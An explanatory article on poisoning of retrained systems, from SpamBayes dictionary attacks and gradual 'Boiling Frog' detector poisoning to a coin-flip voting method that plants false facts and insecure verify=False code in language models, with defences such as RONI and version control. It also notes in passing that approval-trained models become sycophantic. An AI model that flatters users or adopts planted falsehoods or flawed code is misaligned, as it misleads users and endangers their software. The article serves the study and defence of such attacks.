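# Feedback poisoning and regression in retrained AI systems, and version control as a defence

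## How models are retrained on feedback

Feedback poisoning means giving an AI system false or manipulative ratings, labels or reports so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. It is possible because many developers repeatedly collect users' and paid annotators' opinions of a system's answers, train on those opinions and release the result as a new version. Spam filters worked this way long before chatbots did. Even without an attack, a new version can do worse at something an earlier version did well, which engineers call a regression. Developers have two main defences. They can check feedback before training on it, and they can keep a record of every version and what went into it, so that they can trace a fault and restore an earlier version.

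After a model answers a prompt, the user judges the answer by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, by picking the better of two answers, or unintentionally, by keeping or deleting code that the model wrote. The developer turns these judgements into training data and uses it to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. This produces a candidate for the next version, which staff test and release if the results satisfy them. Users then judge the new version's answers, and the process repeats.

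Developers update their models at very different rates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model at Cursor that gets a new version as often as every five hours. Some developers continue training from the weights already in service, while OpenAI goes back to a base model for its ChatGPT updates and repeats the later stages of training. Old versions can still influence the new one, because some of the example answers used in those stages come from existing models.

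### From judgements to a reward

Developers receive judgements in two main forms. A vote marks a single answer as good or bad. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Votes are more plentiful than pairs, and cheaper and faster to collect (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*). Most chat products gather votes from the public. Pairs carry more information per judgement, and the older training methods need them.

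The best known of those methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide it into three phases. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. They then have that model produce pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdicts. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts scores into the chance that a person prefers one answer to another:

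P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high chances to the choices people made.

In the last phase, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Without it, the language model could start producing strange text that the reward model was not trained on and scores wrongly. In production, the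 score is usually a weighted sum. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and how much users like the answers, and the weights affect the outcome as much as the signals do. RLHF is attractive to an attacker because a false label changes the reward model, which then scores answers to prompts that no person ever labelled.

### One label, worked through

Direct preference optimization, DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF trade-off between reward and drift, whose best solution has a known form: each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, this formula expresses the reward through the probabilities, as β times the logarithm of their ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels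 when two answers to the same prompt are compared. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, which needs only the language model and the pairs:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer marked as better and y⁻ the answer marked as worse. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this round of training. The logarithms are natural, σ is the function given above, and β is a positive number that controls how close the new model stays to the reference model. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

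Take a toy model with only three possible answers to the question of Australia's capital: Canberra (60%), Sydney (30%) and a refusal to answer (10%). A hostile annotator marks Sydney as better than Canberra. Let β be 0.1. Before the update the model and its reference are the same, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. The slope of the loss, which Rafailov and colleagues derive, pushes Sydney up and Canberra down with a force of β times σ(0), or 0.05. With a learning rate of 10 the step is 0.5. If each answer in the toy model has one adjustable score, and probabilities are proportional to e raised to that score, then Sydney's share grows by a factor of e^0.5 and Canberra's shrinks by the same factor:

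| Answer | Before | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.495 | 51.6% |
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.364 | 38.0% |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.100 | 10.4% |

The loss falls to 0.644, so the model has improved by the only measure used in training, which doesn't take into account whether the label is true. A learning rate of 10 is far too high for a real system. At a learning rate of 1, one label raises Sydney's probability from 30% to 32%, and ten identical labels raise it to 51%.

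In real models, all answers share the same weights, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents cases of "likelihood displacement", in which the loss falls steadily while the preferred answer becomes less probable along with the rejected one. The lost probability goes to some other answer, which may be a harmless paraphrase or may mean the opposite. The effect appears even after training on a single prompt with one-word answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a fall in the probability of both answers as a common outcome of DPO. So an attacker who submits one pair can count on widening the gap between the probabilities of its two answers, but not on making the wanted answer more frequent.

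KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, works from votes. Write r for log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), the amount by which training has raised or lowered the answer's probability. Then, in the version that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend,

loss for a thumbs-up = λ₊ − λ₊ σ( β (r − z₀) )

loss for a thumbs-down = λ₋ − λ₋ σ( β (z₀ − r) )

The new symbol z₀ is the KL divergence between the model and its reference, which measures how far the model has drifted overall. The software estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. A liked answer has to gain more than this overall drift for the loss to fall much. β, usually 0.1, sets how quickly further gains stop counting. λ₊ and λ₋ are the weights on liked and disliked answers, both 1 by default.

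These weights matter when one kind of vote is scarce. For a data set with one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise a λ₊ of 10 to 15. Each thumbs-up then counts ten to fifteen times as much as a thumbs-down, whether it is sincere or false.

KTO has some built-in tolerance of bad data. An example whose r has moved very far from z₀ contributes almost nothing to further training, which helps if r has moved against the label because the label is wrong. But r is zero for every example at the start of a round, so this protection only takes effect later in the round.

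Neither method guarantees that the model will favour the answer most labels support. Suppose that 60% of the labels on a pair favour one answer and 40% the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the best DPO model can still give the minority's answer more often if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. With β at 0.1, the reference model must have given that answer about 58 times as often as the majority's. This helps protect a well-known fact against a fresh attack, because the reference model already favours the true answer. It also makes repair harder. Once a falsehood is firmly established in a version that serves as the reference for the next, a bare majority of honest labels may fail to remove it. In this situation, KTO with equal weights shifts the balance towards the majority's answer.

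### Testing a candidate

One of the two checks developers rely on before a full release is an offline evaluation, in which they run the candidate model on a fixed set of prompts and score the answers, automatically or by hand. Because the prompts stay the same, developers can compare the scores of the old and new versions. However, an average score can hide negative flips, which are items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The evaluation also finds only the faults that someone has written a test for. OpenAI's tests in 2025 covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and a separate set of safety tests could block a release. Its staff also spent time talking to each candidate.

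In an A/B test, the developer gives the candidate to a small share of live users, leaves the rest on the old version and compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Jackson and colleagues counted, among other things, how often a model's edits survived in the user's code. Live traffic includes prompts that no test author would have thought of. But where votes are both the training signal and the measure of success, the test is close to circular, because a candidate trained to earn thumbs-up votes will tend to earn more of them whether or not its answers are better.

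### Where the fault comes from

A retrained model may be worse than the previous version because an attacker supplied false feedback, or because honest users rewarded the wrong thing. People often like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their approval can become more agreeable but less accurate. Searching for dishonest feedback will not reveal the cause in that case, because the users voted sincerely.

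A fault may also come from something other than the weights. Users interact with a version of the system that includes the weights, settings, surrounding code and system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Changing the settings, code or prompt can alter the answers without any training. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to soften a fault in newly released weights, and started to replace the weights only on the Monday. Such an edit can also introduce a fault within hours. A developer can check whether a fault came from something other than the new weights by running the old weights with the new prompt and code, provided that both still exist. Telling hostile feedback from sincere but misleading feedback is harder, because a dishonest thumbs-up looks the same in the data as an honest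 one.

### What an attacker controls

The damage an attacker can do depends on which parts of a training example they can control. An ordinary user has the least access. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes such a user, who chooses the prompt and the vote but not the text of the answer, which always comes from the model. The user can reward a false statement only after getting the model to produce it.

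An annotator, or anyone who can alter stored labels, decides which of two answers counts as better, but does not write the answers and often does not choose the prompts. The labels probably have more influence, though, because the developer has paid for them and has less reason to doubt them.

People who can write training examples themselves, such as a data supplier, an insider or a contributor to a public data set, have the most control, because they set the prompt, the answers and the label. They can most easily plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They put the trigger in the prompt and the behaviour they want in the preferred answer. Hillel and colleagues note that most earlier research on poisoned preferences assumed an attacker who controlled both prompt and answer. Few people have that access, but anyone with a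 free account can vote on answers.

### What laboratories disclose

By 2026 there is little doubt that large commercial models are trained on data from their users. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six developers' policies, found that all six train on chats by default and that some offer no way to opt out. The European Union's AI Act has since forced developers to disclose more. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. The template includes one yes-or-no question about data from users' interactions with the model and another about user data from the provider's other products.

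Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and states that chats users submit with the thumbs and feedback buttons may be used in training. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark also reports the use of both preference data and user data, but gives almost no detail. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from the company formerly named xAI, reports both as well. It adds that the data for Grok 4.5's successor, Grok 4.6, included anonymized records of people's work in Cursor. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) acknowledges the use of human-preference data and chats with its Gemini apps.

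OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) differs from the others in listing "No" for interactions with the model and "Yes" for products such as ChatGPT and Codex. The "No" probably means little, because the public had hardly had a chance to interact with Astra, which reached the European market a day after the date of the summary.

According to OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or down, the entire conversation may be used for training. Business customers are opted out by default. OpenAI does not specify which parts of these conversations it uses. If developers train on the user's messages as well as the model's, voting is closer to writing training text than the ranking above suggests. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule, with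 storage for up to five years, and adds that the company separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. This is good for privacy, but it may also make it harder to notice that several hundred suspicious votes came from one account.

None of these summaries gives the number of votes used in training, their weight against other reward signals, or any method of screening them for manipulation. The template provides only broad size bands, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpacexAI all put their text in the top band, "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, covers 80 published summaries and lists 46 models for which the lab could find no summary. It gives the summaries for Astra, Opus 5 and Muse Spark a D+ for usefulness.

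Outsiders therefore cannot work out the poisoning ratio, the share of training data an attacker would have supplied, for any of these models. Researchers who test attacks have to assume a ratio, and only the laboratories know how close it is to the real one.

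## Spam filters and anomaly detectors: early attacks on retraining

Researchers first studied attacks on retraining in spam filters and network monitors. Both kinds of system need frequent retraining because spam and network traffic keep changing, and both learn from data that outsiders send them. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 Google paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, called spam filtering a success story for machine learning. A year later, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a small amount of hostile mail could ruin a popular filter.

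### Poisoning SpamBayes

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described attacks on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They considered an organisation that retrains the filter every week or so on all the mail its staff receive. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and that every hostile message would enter the training data correctly labelled as spam. The attacker therefore does all the damage through the text.

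SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (typical of good mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

score(w) = s(w) / ( s(w) + h(w) )

Here s(w) is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and h(w) is the share of good messages that contain it. The program adjusts the scores of rare words slightly. It then combines the scores of up to 150 words in a new message, choosing those furthest from 0.5, and labels the message spam, good or unsure.

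In what Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that each contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 good messages, a word that appears in 50 good messages and 5 spam messages has a spam score of 0.09. After 101 dictionary messages are added as spam, the word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.68. The score of a rarer word, found in five good messages and no spam, rises from 0 to 0.95. Most of the words that identify a person's mail as genuine, such as names and technical terms, are similarly rare, which is why so few attack messages are enough.

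Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of real mail, much of it from the energy company Enron. With 101 hostile messages in a training set of about 10,000 (1%), the filter misclassified 36% of good mail. They judged that most users would then gain nothing from the filter. The hostile messages contained the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, a list that worked better than an English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

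The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. When hostile messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined. A limit on message length would have stopped this version of the attack, though Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adapt to such checks.

They also tested a focused attack, which aims to block one message that the victim has not yet received. A dishonest contractor, for example, could send spam full of a competitor's name, products and staff, so that the filter hides the competitor's bid. The attacker has to guess the words in the target message. When the attacker guessed 30% of them and sent 300 messages to a mailbox of 5,000, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. This percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets.

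### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures what each message does to the filter before the message enters the training data:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the mail already collected.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the candidate message.
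3. Run both filters on the 50 test messages and compare their mistakes.
4. Do this five times with different samples and average the results.
5. Discard the candidate if it makes the filter substantially worse.

The small training sets help because one message among 20 has a visible effect that would disappear among 10,000. In the experiment, training on any dictionary message reduced the number of good messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while training on an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values rejected every dictionary message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages tested. The gap is fairly narrow, however, and Nelson and colleagues described the experiment as preliminary.

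Each candidate message requires up to ten small training runs and 500 test classifications, so 10,000 new messages would require up to 100,000 training runs and five million classifications. Reusing the same five samples, and the filters trained on them, for every candidate would roughly halve the work. SpamBayes learns by counting words, so an organisation could probably manage this much computation. Testing every vote this way with a language model would take far more, so present-day feedback filters need less demanding tests.

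RONI failed against the focused attack. A focused message damages the filter's handling of a future email, and none of the 50 test messages resembles that email closely enough to reveal the damage. RONI also takes its test messages from the collected mail, so it works only if most of that mail is clean.

Another defence by Nelson and colleagues adjusted the filter's thresholds to fit the scores in the latest data. This stopped the filter from classifying good mail as spam, but the filter then labelled almost all real spam "unsure", even at a poisoning ratio of 1%.

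In April 2008, Justin Mason shared the work with the filter's users and maintainers on the SpamBayes mailing list and suggested that RONI might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. Nelson's (2010) doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reproduced four real emails that advertised nothing, three of them packed with unusual words. He called them suspiciously similar to his attacks, but the similarity does not show that anyone sent them to poison a filter.

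### Raising the dose week by week

A dictionary attack changes the filter abruptly, so a careful operator may notice. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a slower attack on a detector that monitors a large computer network for abnormal traffic. They named the attack "Boiling Frog", after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heating water.

The detector uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns in which traffic on the network's links usually rises and falls together. It raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic doesn't fit those patterns. The attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic along a particular route undetected, so it first sends junk traffic along that route. If the amount of junk varies enough, the detector learns that large swings on the route are normal.

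The operator retrains the detector each week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the detector flagged. This check becomes less reliable as the detector learns from the attacker's junk traffic that it failed to flag. In the first week, the attacker adds so little junk that most of it passes. The retrained detector tolerates slightly larger swings in traffic, so the attacker can add slightly more the following week, and this continues until the detector no longer flags the flood.

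Nelson's dissertation reports that the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods before poisoning. After three weeks in which the attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, it missed 50%, and with growth of 15% a week it missed more than 70%. On the slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic. It rejected more on the 15% schedule at first, but within about a month it was too corrupted to reject much of that either.

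An attacker who acts in a single week needs to raise traffic by about 18% to reach the same 50%. Growth of 5% a week compounds to almost 16% over three weeks, so a gradual attacker ends up adding nearly as much traffic. The main advantage of the gradual attack is that no week looks very different from the one before. It also leaves the operator with no obvious last good week, which makes it harder to decide how far to roll back.

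These results come from simulated traffic whose normal behaviour stayed the same from week to week. The researchers had six months of real measurements from Abilene, an American research network, but that traffic changed so much that the detector often performed badly without any attack. They argued that a detector that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to do better under real ones. This is a reasonable argument that the detector is vulnerable, but the exact percentages may not carry over to a live network.

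Rubinstein and colleagues also built a more robust detector, ANTIDOTE, which measures the spread of traffic using medians, so that a few extreme values have little influence. With traffic growing by 2% a week, ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while the original detector missed more than half. Attacks that increased traffic faster did some damage at first, but became less effective as ANTIDOTE rejected more of the junk. However, the attacks had been designed for the original detector, and Nelson left open how well ANTIDOTE would withstand an attack designed for it.

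### How many points it takes

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a simple detector that represents each event as a point and takes the mean of its training points as the centre of normal behaviour. The detector accepts any new point within a fixed distance of the centre, called the radius, and flags everything else. It updates the centre after each point it accepts.

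Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points and the attacker wants it to accept something two radii from the centre, so the centre has to move one radius. The best hostile point lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target, because the detector would reject anything further out. Each update moves the edge a little, and the attacker places the next point on the new edge.

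If every new point has a fixed weight of 1/1,000, each hostile point moves the centre by 1/1,000 of a radius, and the attacker needs 1,000 points to move it one radius. If the centre is instead the mean of all points seen, starting with 1,000 original points, each new point counts for less than the last. The first hostile point moves the centre by about 1/1,000 of a radius, and the thousandth by about 1/2,000. After i hostile points are added to n original ones, the centre has moved about ln(1 + i/n) radii. This equals 1 when i = n(e − 1), or about 1,718 points for n = 1,000.

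The gap widens quickly for more distant targets:

| Distance the centre must move | Points needed, fixed weight | Points needed, mean of all points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,086 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,413 |

Keeping all the data looks much safer, but it also prevents the detector from adapting to legitimate changes in traffic. If normal traffic shifts permanently after 10,000 points, the mean of all points moves 9% of the way to the new level over the next 1,000 points. With a fixed weight of 1/1,000, the centre moves 63% of the way. Kloft and Laskov therefore considered unlimited memory impractical, and also examined detectors that keep a fixed number of points and discard one whenever a new one arrives. Discarding the oldest point or a random one gave no real protection. Even discarding the point most similar to the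 new one, which keeps the data varied, left the attacker's progress roughly proportional to the number of points sent.

Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic worked much better. Let ν be that share, and suppose that the centre has already moved D radii. A hostile point pushes it forward by 1/n of a radius, while an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

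An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by a full radius requires half the traffic. This result assumes that the detector keeps learning from honest points that fall outside the shifted boundary. If it rejects them, it loses the data that would pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov dealt with this case by stopping learning once false alarms exceed a set limit. Their experiments on recorded web traffic and real attacks closely matched the theory.

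*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) later extended poisoning to a more sophisticated type of classifier. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Feizi objected that defences usually assume a maximum number of poisoned samples, which an attacker may be able to exceed with little effort. They proposed that defences also use the data's timestamps. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot study attacks on tools meant to detect when malware has changed.

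### False "not spam" reports against Gmail

The Berkeley experiments assumed that hostile mail was always labelled as spam in the training data. Nelson and colleagues warned that an attacker who could get mail labelled as good might do more harm, by causing the filter to let spam into the inbox. Gmail users can apply that label themselves by reporting a message as "not spam".

In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on spam and abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the Gmail filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but didn't say whether any of them changed what Gmail delivered.

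Bursztein recommended limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, either with a cap or by giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. Kloft and Laskov's formula shows why this should help. But a cap on each account limits an attacker only if accounts are hard to get, and Bursztein noted that such limits had contributed to an active black market in accounts and addresses.

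He also advised developers to compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic before deploying it. That should expose a sudden mass of false reports, but a Boiling Frog attack could still pass because each version differs only slightly from the last. His remaining measure is to require every new classifier to pass an offline evaluation on a "golden" set of attacks and normal content. This is better suited to slow poisoning, since the standard stays the same while the model drifts. Like RONI, however, it will miss an attack aimed at one company's bid unless the set contains a very similar message.

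## One user poisoning a language model with votes

The spammers who attacked Gmail wrote the messages they reported as "not spam", but a chatbot user votes on text the model wrote. If the model never claims that the Federal Reserve has just raised interest rates by 1.5 percentage points, no vote can reward that claim. In July 2025, Hilel and colleagues published a way round this restriction that needs only an ordinary account.

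### The coin-flip prompt

The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and reply with one given sentence for heads and another for tails, without any explanation. One sentence is false and the other is true. In one prompt from the experiments, heads gives the made-up claim that Wag is an animal from the African jungle, and tails gives the correct claim that Wag is a dog-walking app. The attacker clicks thumbs-up when the model replies with the false sentence and thumbs-down when it replies with the true one, then asks again.

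Each click creates a training example that consists of the prompt, the answer and the vote. The model generated the answer, so the attacker has done nothing that the interface forbids. Users cannot write training text directly, but the attacker gets around this restriction by including the false sentence word for word in the prompt, so that the model only has to copy it.

Language models don't choose between the two answers with equal probability, but the attack doesn't need them to. In a 2026 poster, Hilel and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer to such a prompt 43% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and 68% for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The GPT-5 figure suggests that the first half of the attack works on a commercial model. Only OpenAI could carry out the second half, which is training GPT-5 on the votes.

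### Why an even chance works best

A simpler prompt would tell the model to repeat the false sentence. Training raises the probability of a rewarded answer, but the model would already give this one nearly every time, so a thumbs-up would hardly change the model. Alternatively, the attacker could ask an ordinary question and wait for the model to make the false claim on its own. A vote for an answer that improbable would change the model a great deal, but the model might never produce one.

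A prompt that produces the false answer about half the time avoids both problems. In a toy model with two possible answers, each with one adjustable score, a thumbs-up for the false answer raises its score in proportion to one minus its probability. The increase is 0.99 if the answer had a 1% chance, 0.5 if it had a 50% chance and 0.01 if it had a 99% chance. The attacker can cast this vote only when the false answer appears, so the average effect of one attempt is the increase multiplied by the answer's probability, which is about 0.01 at 1%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%. One attempt at even odds therefore has about 25 times the effect of one at either extreme. Also voting down the true answer whenever it appears doubles the effect at all odds, so even odds remain the best. At Zephyr's 68%, the effect would be only about an eighth below the maximum.

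The random choice also changes what the votes reward. Both sentences obey the instruction equally well, so the only consistent difference between the liked and disliked answers is their content. Training therefore favours the false content.

### From the attack prompt to ordinary questions

The intended victim is someone who simply asks what a Wag is. The attacker doesn't care how the model answers requests for coin flips. Hilel and colleagues warn that expecting training on such odd prompts to affect only odd prompts gives a false sense of security.

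The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a sentence more probable after one prompt tends to make it more probable after similar prompts. The attacker can increase the similarity by ending the coin-flip prompt with the target question, "What is Wag?", so that the same words come just before the answer in the attack and in an innocent conversation.

The loss function doesn't guarantee that the planted behaviour will generalise, so how far it does has to be tested. According to the poster, mixing ordinary feedback with the false votes helped it generalise, possibly because varied data makes it harder for training to tie the false sentence to the peculiar wording of the attack prompts. If so, a developer can't count on honest votes to weaken the attack.

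### What the experiments found

Hilel and colleagues trained models with about seven billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The first version of the paper used only one, Zephyr-7B-beta. The standard training set contained 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 200 poisoned ones (10%), and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. At one vote a minute, a single person could cast 200 votes in an afternoon.

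The training method was KTO, with β at its usual 0.1. The first version made one pass through 2,000 examples in batches of 33, giving about 60 updates, each with an average of three poisoned votes. It used the common memory-saving method of training only a small set of added weights, and a run took less than an hour on one data-centre chip.

The invented animal had extra details, such as three tails or an ability to swim, so the votes did not all concern the same sentence. The false financial news included the emergency interest-rate rise, a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 share index and a jump in American unemployment to 10.4%. For the third test, the attacker asked for Python code that fetches data from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and used the coin to decide whether to include the setting verify=False, which turns off the check that the server belongs to Binance. The program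 still runs normally, but someone who controls the network could impersonate the exchange and read whatever the program sends.

Hilel and colleagues tested the planted facts mainly with multiple-choice questions that offered the model a false statement and a clean one. The table gives the share of questions on which the model chose the false statement.

| Planted content | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
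|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animal, with the target question added to the attack prompt | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% |
| False financial news, with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones | 34% | 73% |

A result of 51% means that the model went from nearly always rejecting the animal to choosing it about as often as random guessing between two options would. It clearly favoured the falsehood only when the target question was added. The news result looks stronger, but the model already chose the false headline a third of the time before the poisoning. The news result's gain of 47 percentage points is about the same as the animal's in the first row.

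The last row is the most worrying for a large provider because the attacker supplied only 1% of the data. Hilel and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the number of poisoned votes rather than their share, which agrees with the claim in the title of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

Scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a standard exam in general knowledge and academic subjects, barely changed. The poisoned model would therefore have passed an offline evaluation of this kind. The exam has no questions about Wags, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted has no reason to add one.

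### Choosing a false statement and writing one

Most people ask a chatbot a question and read its answer, rather than giving it two statements to choose from. When Hilel and colleagues tested the models this way, the invented facts mostly did not appear. The highest rate was 16%, reached with 5,000 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000. Their poster gives lower figures for large amounts of data, 11% for the animal and 8% for the news. A single user could not realistically supply half of all the feedback for a product with millions of users.

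The results of the two tests differ so much because a multiple-choice question offers only one alternative to the false statement, while in an open-ended answer the model could write many other things. Suppose that poisoning raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the clean alternative has a probability of one in two thousand. The model will then choose the false sentence whenever a test offers both, but will write it in only one conversation out of a thousand.

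The multiple-choice results still matter where people use a model to judge statements, for example to check a headline or rank search results. They are poor evidence that the model will tell an ordinary user about an African animal called a Wag. The phrase "knowledge injection" in the paper's title fits the effect on judging statements much better than the effect on what the model tells users.

Insecure code is the exception. After poisoning, 60% of the programs the model wrote in open-ended tests contained the flaw. The first version of the paper reported 53% on its code test, against a baseline of 0% to 3%. This is probably because the flaw is one short setting in a line the model would have written anyway, and plenty of public code contains it. The votes only had to make the model favour one familiar way of writing that line over another. Describing the Wag as an animal would require the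 model to replace its whole answer with something it had no other reason to write.

This result also has the most direct consequences, because programmers run code that they have not read closely, and the flawed program shows no sign that anything is wrong. However, the evidence is thin, because it covers only one vulnerability in one programming library, and the setting is well known enough that many code-checking tools flag it. It is unknown whether votes could plant a subtler flaw.

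### The revised paper

In the first version, Hilel and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only KTO, on one model, with two factual prompts, four headlines and one coding flaw. They warned that their choice of content might have influenced the results, and that providers might already filter out such votes.

The revised version has a new subtitle, *Characterizing the Fragility of RLHF Against Unprivileged Knowledge Injection*, and makes larger claims. In the new abstract, Hilel and colleagues write that preference tuning can perform "durable knowledge-level updates" and that the vulnerability is not specific to one loss function. The home page of Bhagwat, one of the two lead authors, lists this version as a poster at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Workshop papers generally get lighter review than main-programme papers.

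The second claim depends on experiments with DPO, which produced effects of 11% and 5%. Hilel and colleagues call these comparable to the effects of KTO, which is fair for the open-ended results on the poster (11% and 8%) but not for the multiple-choice results (51% to 80.7%). The DPO experiments suggest that the attack doesn't depend entirely on KTO, but their effects are too small to show that the two methods are equally vulnerable. Likelihood displacement may also make DPO less reliable for the attacker, since the falsehood can become less probable even when the labels favour it.

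The new subtitle mentions RLHF, but neither KTO nor DPO uses a separate reward model. A reward model could make the attack worse by spreading the influence of the false votes to other prompts. It could also weaken the attack, because it scores only what the language model writes. A language model that never describes a Wag as an animal would never be rewarded for doing so. The abstract reports results only for KTO and DPO, so it doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

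The word "durable" also needs qualifying. Unlike the effect of a misleading prompt, the planted behaviour outlasts the attacker's conversation and reaches other users, but it is less likely to survive the next update. OpenAI goes back to a base model for its ChatGPT updates, so a planted falsehood would probably fade unless the company reused the same votes or trained the new model on the poisoned model's answers. If a developer instead continued training the deployed model, the falsehood would carry over, and later honest votes would correct it only if users happened to ask about it.

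Some numbers also differ between documents. False news reached 86.7% in multiple choice on the poster and 80.7% in the paper. The test used only a few headlines, so a different training run could easily explain the six-point gap, which is a reason to treat the percentages as approximate.

### From simulated votes to a live product

Hilel and colleagues assembled the feedback with a script that matched coin-flip prompts to prepared answers and attached the votes. They did not attack a production system, which would have harmed its users. Their method is a reasonable way to study how hostile votes affect training, but it leaves out everything that happens between a user's click and a training run.

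A provider may discard most votes, limit how many it takes from each account or give them little weight beside its other reward signals. Any of these would reduce the attack's effect, and the attacker can't look up which apply. After casting 200 votes, the attacker would have to wait for the next version, test it, and guess whether a failure came from filtering, a low weight or bad luck.

The honest feedback in the simulation is artificial too. GPT-4, rather than the public, rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and Zephyr's developers had already trained the model on this dataset. The honest examples may therefore have taught the model little, while the poisoned ones were new to it. Fresh and varied votes from real users might counteract the poison more strongly.

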